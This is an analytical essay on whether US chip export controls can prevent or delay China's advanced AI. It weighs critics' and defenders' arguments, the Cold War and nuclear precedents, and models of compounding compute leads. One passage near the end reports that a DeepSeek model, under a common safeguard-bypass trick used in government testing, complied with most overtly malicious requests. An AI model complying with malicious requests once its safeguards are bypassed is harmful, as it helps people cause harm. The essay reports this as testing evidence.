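# Whether China can be prevented from developing advanced AI, and whether trying is worth the effort

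## What preventing a rival's AI would mean

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips needed to build advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, that are at or near the best in the world at a given date. These restrictions are export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, services or technology to listed places or buyers. Analysts disagree about whether the controls can work and whether they are worth the effort. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that China will keep advancing anyway because its laboratories adapt to scarce hardware, smugglers supply some of the restricted chips, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense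 of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, accepts that China will progress. It argues that the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI development and limit its scale, and were never meant to stop it. The time gained lets America and its allies expand their own chip supply and put their own AI systems to use first.

Part of this disagreement is about the policy's purpose. Chatham House's main evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model despite the controls. The release is good evidence that the controls did not stop DeepSeek, but it does not show whether the company would have built the model sooner, or built a better one, with all the chips it wanted.

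### Four aims

Prevention, strictly, means keeping a rival from ever reaching a given capability. Few people now defend it as a goal. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a review of current controls and pending bills, advises policymakers to think of export controls as a way to slow China. It cites the Cold War, when the Western committee that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc delayed its adversaries but didn't stop them from getting what they were after. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that enforcement was far easier then, because the technologies were usually bulky and slow to change and the United States sold the Soviet Union little besides grain. An embargo on chips to China is therefore unlikely to do more than buy time, and may do less than the Cold War controls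 did.

Delay means making a rival reach a capability later than it otherwise would. Delay is easily confused with lag, the number of months since the frontier (the most capable models in existence) was at the level of the follower's best model today. Suppose Chinese companies would have matched some American model in January without controls, but match it in October with them. The delay is nine months. The lag also depends on when the Americans built their model, and therefore on American money and skill as well as what Washington does to China. Researchers can estimate lag by testing models, but they have to infer delay because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

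Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, judge export controls a failure because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening. But the gap could have narrowed whether the controls did nothing or held back a rival that would otherwise have drawn level.

Most defenders of the controls want to delay China's progress. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter rules could secure American models a lead of 12 to 24 months. (Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.) *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), ties the value of such a lead to when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, a shortage of chips could keep China from deploying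 it at scale when doing so would matter. If it takes a decade, China will probably have built its own chip industry, and American firms will have given up revenue from sales to China for nothing.

A government can also try to limit how widely a rival runs a model it already has. Training a model and running it to answer users, known as inference, both require chips. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. But he also cites press reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may sit unused, many of them in badly run state-backed data centres, which would be surprising if chips were scarce. According to a commentary in The Washington Times (2026), trained models can also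 run on less advanced hardware if there is plenty of it. If so, withholding only the best chips would hamper training more than everyday use.

The last aim is to keep advanced AI out of military use. It has the widest support but may be the hardest to pursue separately. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a critic of the controls, accepts that Washington is right to keep advanced AI technology from China's military. It objects to cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market to do so. But an army can use a civilian model. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and chip licences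 cannot control who does. Chip controls can still limit how good civilian models are and how many copies an army can run, but those limits serve the earlier aims of delaying China's AI and restricting its scale.

### One ban, two verdicts

The ban on selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines shows how a policy can delay a rival without stopping it. In 2018 the US government began pressing the Netherlands not to let the Dutch firm ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on the most advanced chips, to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Dutch government blocked the sale. SMIC would otherwise have had its first EUV machine in 2019.

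In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by SMIC at "7 nanometres", an industry label for a generation of chips. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the American rules of the time set their threshold at 14 to 16 nanometres. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC used older deep ultraviolet machines, which print less finely, and split each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had used the same technique for its own early 7-nanometre chips. The ban did not keep China from crossing the threshold, and Chatham House cites the phone as a case of controls failing.

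The same ban does seem to have delayed China's production of AI chips. Miller argues in AI Frontiers that without it, SMIC would probably have bought many more EUV machines, the Chinese state would have invested more, and SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. The American commerce secretary testified that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024, China had legally imported around a million chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The counterfactual is Miller's judgement and the production figure comes from a government with a stake in it, so neither is a precise measure of the delay. But China probably would not have bought a million weakened chips if it could have made AI chips in quantity itself.

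Holding back China's chipmaking does not necessarily hold back its AI models. Miller himself concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, though they had held back the factories.

### What goes into a frontier model

A company trains a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. This takes thousands of linked chips weeks or months. Researchers have observed that models improve fairly predictably as training runs grow, a pattern they call scaling laws. Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is therefore a central input, and it depends on both the number and the quality of the chips.

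American companies design most of those chips. American Action Forum cites figures for late 2025 in which chips from three of them provide 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity: Nvidia 67 per cent, Google 18 and Amazon 11. These shares include chips used abroad, such as Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips in Taiwan, using equipment from a handful of suppliers. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and only ASML makes EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each.

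An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor that keep it supplied with data. China makes little HBM. According to Miller, most of the HBM paired with Huawei's AI processors in mid-2025 was bought or smuggled from abroad.

These are the inputs that a foreign government can withhold, though not all equally well. Chipmaking machines are hard to smuggle because they are heavy and ship in small numbers, and they are hard to install and maintain without the maker's help. Chips are made by the million and are easy to hide. Design software can cross a border without leaving a physical trace. CSIS therefore rates controls on machines as potentially effective and is much less hopeful about controls on chips.

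The United States has little control over the other inputs. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, plenty of data, and abundant cheap energy. Trying to withhold talent could backfire, because more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to a count by the research group MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. Sources disagree about capital. Anthropic says Chinese developers lack the money to compete at the frontier, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that the chip bans were.

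Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less compute, and customs checks can't stop ideas from spreading. Chatham House cites this as a reason chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Anthropic answers that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the side with more chips will also tend to find more improvements. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on how fast discoveries spread compared with how fast the better-equipped side makes new ones.

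The remaining input is other companies' models. A developer can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is called distillation, or "adversarial" distillation when the stronger model's owner forbids it. The owner can close accounts it suspects of doing this, and in June 2026 the American government briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

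### American controls from 2018 to 2026

The pressure over EUV machines was part of a broad effort to keep China behind in semiconductors, and AI was not yet the main concern. In 2019 the first Trump administration also cut Huawei off from American technology, including chips.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, under President Biden, an early interest in preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI turned into a concern with slowing China in particular over 2021 and 2022. Miller, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, says the real cause of the 2022 controls was a conclusion within the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

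The U.S. rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of high-end AI chips, some computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar controls. The stated purpose of the U.S. rules was to limit China's ability to make chips for "uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which reads like a restriction on military and similar uses. The strategic goals that CSIS lists go much further: to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, to prevent China from designing and making such chips itself, and to prevent it from developing its own advanced chipmaking machines. People who judge the policy by its stated purpose will reach a different verdict from people who judge it by these goals, even if they agree on the facts.

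Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, mainly to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the 2022 limits. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world, with quotas for many countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries. Chatham House calls the rule the fullest expression of the idea that chips are a chokepoint. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, two months after adding dozens of Chinese organisations to the trade blacklist.

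Biden's officials described their approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the controls kept expanding until they covered large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. In 2026 the Trump administration has loosened them by opening the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip better than anything China makes, with a 25 per cent tariff. The House of Representatives, meanwhile, has passed a bill to extend export control law to remote access (renting time on chips in a data centre abroad).

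### Two meanings of shaping governance

Denial is the general name for withholding inputs from a rival. Many of its critics say that Washington should instead put the effort into shaping how the world governs AI, which can mean two quite different projects.

Both powers could accept a set of rules, such as limits on what either may build or a duty to warn each other of accidents. The standing objection is that neither state could check whether the other was keeping its word. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on television in September 2026 that nobody could verify whether China honoured a commitment on AI. Later that month the two governments nonetheless agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a dialogue due in November, neither of which requires inspections.

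The other project concerns the rules, technical standards and AI systems that other countries adopt. The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes four competing models: binding European law graded by risk, voluntary commitments in the United States, sector-by-sector state direction in China, and a loose set of non-binding international principles. China has promoted its approach through a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan for building AI capacity in other countries in 2024, and a governance action plan in 2025. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that the country that sets standards gives its own companies an advantage abroad, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models may entrench Chinese standards wherever people adopt those models.

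The United States needs Beijing's consent for an agreement but competes with Beijing for influence over other countries, so a policy that helps with one may not help with the other. Anthropic expects a large American lead to help with both, by giving Beijing a reason to bargain and other countries a reason to buy American. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect denial to drive those other countries away. They argue that a government that has seen Washington cut off access overnight will look for a supplier that cannot do the same, and that the nearest one is often Chinese.

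## The case that prevention will fail

In an August 2026 commentary, Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, argued that preventing China from reaching advanced AI is "likely to prove ephemeral". She expects China to do so within a few years whatever Washington does. Because democratic and authoritarian governments would then both have the technology, she wants the United States to push for rules that apply regardless of who is in power.

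Chatham House, the technology consultant Paul Triolo and the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, also doubt that chip controls can stop China. So does Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, after 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses there. They don't all make the same argument, but a combined version would go like this:

1. China has the talent, money and time to replace whatever the United States withholds.
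2. Every control leaks, or engineers find a way around it.
3. So denial can delay China but cannot prevent it from building advanced AI.
4. The delay is worth less than rules that bind both countries.
5. Governments have limited attention and goodwill, and if they spend these on denial they will have too little left for rules.

Defenders usually grant that the controls can only delay China. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a reply to Triolo, argues for keeping the controls in place just long enough for American chips and software to become established abroad, before Chinese chipmakers can compete there. But defenders dispute the claims that this delay is worth less than shared rules and that pursuing it gets in the way of such rules.

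### Replacements and workarounds

Rostoum relies on the careers of two founders as evidence of Chinese talent. Yang Zhilin, whose company released the Kimi K3 model in July 2026, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta, then turned down a job at Apple and returned to China. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and reportedly deliberately hired home-grown researchers. Two founders are a small sample, but Graylin says about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied in China.

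China also has the money to build its own chip industry. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state funding for semiconductors from 2014 through 2030. Since December 2025, Chinese chip factories seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. Those suppliers held less than 15 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls, and their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to CSIS figures cited by the Internet Governance Project.

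Critics often add that the controls caused China's push to make its own chips, and so backfired. The Asia Society replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the controls of 2022, and has wasted billions on it. Both views could be partly right, since a government can want something for years and try harder once a supplier cuts it off. But if China was always going to build its own chip industry, the controls deserve less blame for it, and it's also harder to see how they could prevent it.

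Chatham House argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It compares chips with commercial spyware, a trade that brokers and resellers reportedly helped to expand despite export controls. Regulators are also slow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes the chip-policy analyst Gregory Allen, who said that Chinese customers and their suppliers have an infinite appetite for legal loopholes, while the American government had shown that it could manage one update to its rules a year.

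Engineers can also reduce the need for whatever is restricted. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the cost of processing a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) fell from $20 in late 2022 to seven cents two years later. He adds that about two-thirds of the foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many uses) released in 2023 were open-source, and that researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Triolo notes that larger numbers of weaker chips can also be good enough.

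All this is good evidence that controls leak, but a leaky control can still hurt the country it targets. A laboratory may get some smuggled chips and still have fewer than it wants. The ban on selling EUV machines to China has not leaked, although SMIC found a way to make some advanced chips without them.

### From delay to shared rules

The Internet Governance Project observes that the debate has already moved from whether chip controls can contain China to "for how long". It thinks a lead of six or nine months in semiconductors would be unlikely to decide a war for either side.

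Graylin goes further and argues that there is nothing to win by being first, because AI has no finish line and rivals soon erase any lead. Armies may also be unable to use a short lead, because certifying a model for classified work can take more than a year. He cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

Instead of a lead, Rostoum wants ways to verify what each side is doing, standards for testing models, crisis hotlines between laboratories and governments, agreed red lines on catastrophic capabilities, and channels for reporting incidents. She argues that none of this requires trust, because an AI catastrophe would cross borders and each side has its own reasons to avoid one. That seems right for a hotline, but a government that keeps to a red line needs to know whether the other side is keeping to it too,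 and she does not explain how verification would work.

Graylin uses game theory to argue that cooperation is possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. Graylin thinks commercial competition in AI resembles a repeated Stag Hunt, and military competition resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition and communication make cooperation easier in both.

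He describes the United States as chasing the stag (superintelligence) by itself while China collects hares (everyday uses of AI in factories and hospitals). But this assumes that nobody can catch the stag alone. Many defenders of denial fear that one country could build superintelligence without help and use it to dominate the other. If they are right, the Stag Hunt is the wrong model and being first matters a great deal.

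Finally, the argument holds that trying to deny China advanced AI makes it harder to agree on international rules. Triolo argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime, because no set of safeguards can work globally unless Chinese companies and the Chinese government take part. He also noted that blacklisting Chinese AI organisations had made it harder for them to attend international conferences. Abiri finds that rivalry had already weakened international agreements. A commitment to meet again was the only binding part of the declaration that governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023.

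But rivalry might have produced weak agreements without any export controls. During the Cold War, the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 and another abolishing a class of missiles in 1987, although the West was withholding technology from the Soviet Union throughout. Controls can also give a government something to trade. According to Lind and Mastanduno, some State Department officials under President Carter wanted to ease technology controls to encourage arms control. The United States and China also agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 with many controls still in force. Denial may well make agreement harder, but this step has the weakest evidence of the five.

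### How long the atomic monopoly lasted

Graylin supports his claim that leads don't last with the example of the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which ran from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb drove American policy during those years.

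Most forecasts of when the Soviets would build an atomic bomb were far too long. Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told a Senate committee that they would need 20 to 60 years, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union, scoffed at this and thought they might need only three. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid to late 1950s, many scientists expected it in 1952, and the Air Force was the only institution that got it right. According to the historian Houghton, the consensus was that 1953 was the earliest probable date. Steury's *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* recounts that when the CIA broke up its Office of Reports and Estimates in late 1950, the leading specific complaint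 was the failure to predict the Soviet test.

According to War on the Rocks, Groves based his estimate on the judgement of industrialists who had helped to build the American plants. One of them estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a uranium enrichment plant like the American one, and five years just to develop the barrier inside it. In 1948 Groves wrote that even with complete blueprints they could not have built a bomb in less than a decade. The enrichment plant was a real bottleneck, but the first Soviet bomb did not depend on it because it used plutonium from a reactor.

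Spying also helped the Soviets. Ord (2022) describes their spying on the American and British projects as a dramatic success, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that they had known about the American project since 1942. But the Soviets had started from a strong position. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that a RAND team concluded from papers published in 1939 and 1940 that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any country's. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee in April 1940.

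So a capable state caught up quickly, and the people who knew the technology best were among the most mistaken about how long it would take. That should make anyone cautious about forecasts that China is ten years from making some machine or chip. It is weaker evidence about export controls, because Washington was mainly trying to protect knowledge, which is easier for a spy to steal than the hardware in a data centre.

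### Computers and the Soviet Union

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to withhold computers, machine tools and other technology with military uses from the Soviet bloc.

CoCom's export controls leaked badly. Lind and Mastanduno describe a KGB directorate, set up in 1963 to acquire Western technology, that had about a thousand agents worldwide by the early 1980s. In the best-known breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets milling machinery for making quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder to track. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

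Analysts dispute whether the controls nonetheless held the Soviets back. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's side of the effort and so was not a neutral judge, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, access to that technology made a large difference, and stricter enforcement might have preserved more of the lead.

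Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) report in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that studies measuring the effect of the Cold War export controls did not find substantial evidence of a significant one. Washington relaxed the controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and the Soviet Union never reached parity. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that despite all the smuggling, "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

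These verdicts differ partly because the Soviet economy used what it obtained so badly. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, weapons plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. Lind and Mastanduno cite managers at a Soviet chemical plant who made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Soviet engineers also spent years copying Western chips and factories, and the technology moved on in the meantime. These problems would have kept the Soviet Union behind even without CoCom.

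China is in a much better position than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno note that its firms learned from foreign technology well enough to supply 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells and 80 per cent of its lithium-ion batteries. Galeev and Sastry point out that China can recruit engineers from ASML and TSMC. It can also retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. In 2023, Levin and colleagues thought that organisational problems like those of the Soviet Union still held back Chinese innovation, but the progress of Chinese AI models since then counts against their view.

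Critics usually take this as a reason to expect less from controls today, and they are probably right about evasion. But it also means that each chip withheld may set China back more, because a Chinese laboratory that can get a great deal out of a chip loses more without it. The Soviet Union might have gained little from another thousand computers, since it couldn't use them well.

### States that never got the bomb

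Nuclear weapons also provide some of the best examples of successful denial. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. In the 1970s South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, under American pressure. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan close the reactor at the centre of its weapons programme. Libya bought centrifuge parts on the black market but never got a working enrichment plant, and it gave up its weapons programme in 2003.

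Denying Pakistan nuclear technology delayed its bomb but did not prevent it. In 1978 France backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium plant, so Pakistan enriched uranium instead, using centrifuge designs stolen in the Netherlands. It tested its first bombs in 1998.

Denial was not the only cause in any of these cases. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. It has no such threat to use against Beijing. Libya had little industry of its own. Many other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they did not want the bomb, or did not want their neighbours to have it. These cases are therefore poor evidence that denial would stop a large, determined industrial power. They do show that withholding equipment can matter even when the basic science is public.

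### Which precedent fits AI

Rivals do not always catch up. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years, but it failed to match the United States in computers over four decades.

One reason is that the Soviet bomb of 1949 could destroy a city even if the Americans had better bombs. But computers kept improving, so a country that took ten years to copy one ended up with a machine that was ten years old. AI is improving too, so China could reach every capability that American models have today and still be behind. Rostoum's forecast that China will get advanced AI could be correct even if China never catches up.

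AI also depends on some things that are easy to withhold and others that are hard. Algorithms and trained models are like the design of the bomb, because people can copy them or carry them across a border. Graylin himself writes that software and know-how, unlike large amounts of fissile material, are almost impossible to secure. But an AI programme also needs chips and the machines that make them. Chips, which smugglers can hide, resemble the computers that CoCom tried to control. EUV machines, which are bulky and come from a single company, are more like the equipment for making fissile material.

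Judging by these comparisons, knowledge should spread fastest, chips should leak in substantial but limited numbers, and the machines should be hardest for China to get. Together with China's talent and money, this makes permanent prevention unlikely. How long a delay could last is unclear, because the delays in the precedents ranged from four years to several decades.

### What the critics would do instead

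Even people who agree that chip controls will fail to stop China disagree about what should replace them. Chatham House wants more kinds of control, such as limits on the compute available for training powerful models, restrictions on who may query a model and at what scale, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. A rival would find it much harder to evade all of these at once than to evade one. This is still a strategy of denial, so doubt about chip controls does not by itself lead to Rostoum's conclusion. That conclusion also requires believing that the delay is worth less than the rules and that a government can't pursue both.

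Triolo would narrow the controls to the true frontier. He would drop the restrictions on memory chips and move the threshold for an "advanced" chip from 14 or 16 nanometres to 3 or 2. Graylin would limit controls to military uses and to threats such as biological and nuclear weapons, though he concedes that some controls might gain time in a war. The history of CoCom gives them some support. Lind and Mastanduno judge that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow list of strategic goods. In the 1970s, during a thaw in relations with Moscow, members sought thousands of exceptions a year and enforcement got worse.

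That history is less encouraging for Chatham House's plan, which depends on allies adopting the same controls. CoCom's members faced a common military threat and still quarrelled over the rules and broke them. Today's allies have more trade with China to lose, and Lind and Mastanduno expect them to grow more reluctant as the list of controls gets longer.

Rostoum wants the United States to keep its lead. She calls compute "the deciding factor" and urges Washington to press its advantage in chip factories, power and grid capacity while Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that the United States can. But Huawei's output is low partly because of the ban on EUV machines. If compute matters as much as she thinks, limiting China's supply is worth something even if the limits can't last, and she would still need to show that the rules are worth more.

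## The case for denial as a way to buy time

Rostoum does not estimate the value of a temporary chip shortage in China, but defenders of denial try to. They think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that a delay of that length could achieve much of what prevention would.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic makes this case at length in a May 2026 paper. It describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power.

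In the first scenario, Washington has reduced smuggling, stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad and made it harder for them to distil American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When an American company makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

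In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or sells China more chips, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China deploys its models faster than America does, including in its army and hacking units. Huawei and Alibaba use their data centres to sell cheap, good-enough AI across poorer countries.

America's models are still a few months ahead in this second future, so Anthropic evidently doesn't think a lead that short is worth much. But America's current lead is roughly that size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023. Anthropic is therefore asking Washington to double or triple the present lead, which is harder than protecting it.

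When Anthropic says that China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030, it is describing a forward-looking gap rather than a lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, uses this term for the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A follower that is six months behind and now advances at half the leader's speed will need twelve months to get there. A modest lag can therefore go with a long wait if a shortage of chips slows the follower down.

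### Why a shortage might compound

AI companies need chips for more than training. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on research rather than on training and running its public models. More chips also mean better products, and the revenue from those products pays for more research. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips must train smaller models, test fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of the earlier daily number when demand overwhelmed its servers, according to the Asia Society.

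Smuggling doesn't fully make up for this. FDD points out that smuggled chips tend to arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties, while a large training run needs consistent hardware for weeks at a time.

Epoch AI concludes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that laboratories with a tenth of their richer rivals' compute probably can't make up for the missing chips by innovating, copying or distilling, though it admits that the evidence is thin. Even if scarcity makes engineers inventive, as critics argue, a clever method only helps them catch up if richer laboratories can't use it too. They usually can, especially when the Chinese developer publishes it. A laboratory copying a rival's newest model might still need three months to train its own, even if it knew exactly how the rival had built it. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but Epoch AI guesses that it would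 narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

That supports the claim that a shortage hurts, but Anthropic gives no calculation to show that it hurts enough to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate that can serve as a rough check. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give a lead of about 13 months, half of which Chinese developers win back by distillation.

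Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio is worth a little over three months. Here is what other ratios would give by the same conversion:

- Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls give America about 11 times China's compute. That is worth about 11 months.
- IFP estimates that America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 if no AI chips reached China by sale or smuggling. That is worth 14 to 18 months.
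- A lead of 24 months would take a ratio of about 170.

These ratios don't all count the same chips, so the results are approximate. They suggest that the lower half of Anthropic's range is plausible if distillation also stops, but that restricting chips alone probably won't achieve the upper end.

There is also some evidence against rapid compounding. If a shortage quickly made itself worse, China's lag should have grown since 2022, but it has not grown much. Defenders of denial can answer that smuggling, rented chips and distillation have hidden the effect. They may be right, but then their case depends on closing those routes.

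### If AI speeds up AI research

Some defenders of denial argue that even a small lead would matter because AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to set off very rapid progress in 2027 and 2028, and says that small differences in enforcing chip controls could then decide which country dominates the future.

Suppose two laboratories each advance one step a month, with the follower six steps behind, and each speeds up to two steps a month once its own models are good enough to help with research. When the follower reaches that point, six months after the leader, the leader is twelve steps ahead. The gap in ability has doubled, although the follower is still six months behind on the same path.

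Now suppose the follower can use the leader's models for its own research from the start. Both speed up together, so the gap stays at six steps, but at the new pace those steps take three months instead of six.

The lead grows in months as well as in ability only if the follower speeds up less than the leader did. If a chip shortage limits the follower to one and a half steps a month, it will be eighteen steps and nine months behind after another year.

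The case for buying time therefore holds only if AI speeds up research a good deal, followers can't benefit from the leader's faster progress, and chip supply limits how fast they can advance on their own. The evidence conflicts on whether AI is already speeding up progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own tests show a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

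Followers can currently gain some speed by using the leaders' work. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models as tools in their own AI research. The AI Futures Project says discoveries leak so readily that all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. An American company could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

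The premise that chips would limit the follower has the best support. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in first-rate researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers run out of compute for their experiments. The model describes something that hasn't happened yet, but if it is even roughly right, China could not make up for missing chips with more people.

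### What defenders want the time for

Cyber defence is the most concrete use of a lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A country whose companies get such a model first can repair its systems before an enemy has one. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built the model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

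Supporters of denial also want time to make AI safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe, though he conceded the plan "may be futile". In a close race, companies have more reason to skip tests and governments to put off regulation. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, and that only three of the top 13 Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. When the American government's AI testing centre used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

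Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is not convinced that a large lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that when teams don't know one another's progress, adding competitors raises the danger at low levels of capability but lowers it at higher ones. He also thinks tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

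The most ambitious claim is that the country leading in AI will set the world's norms for it. Anthropic expects better models to attract allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that writes the rules. It expects that coalition to strengthen the lead and give Washington more to bargain with in negotiations with Beijing.

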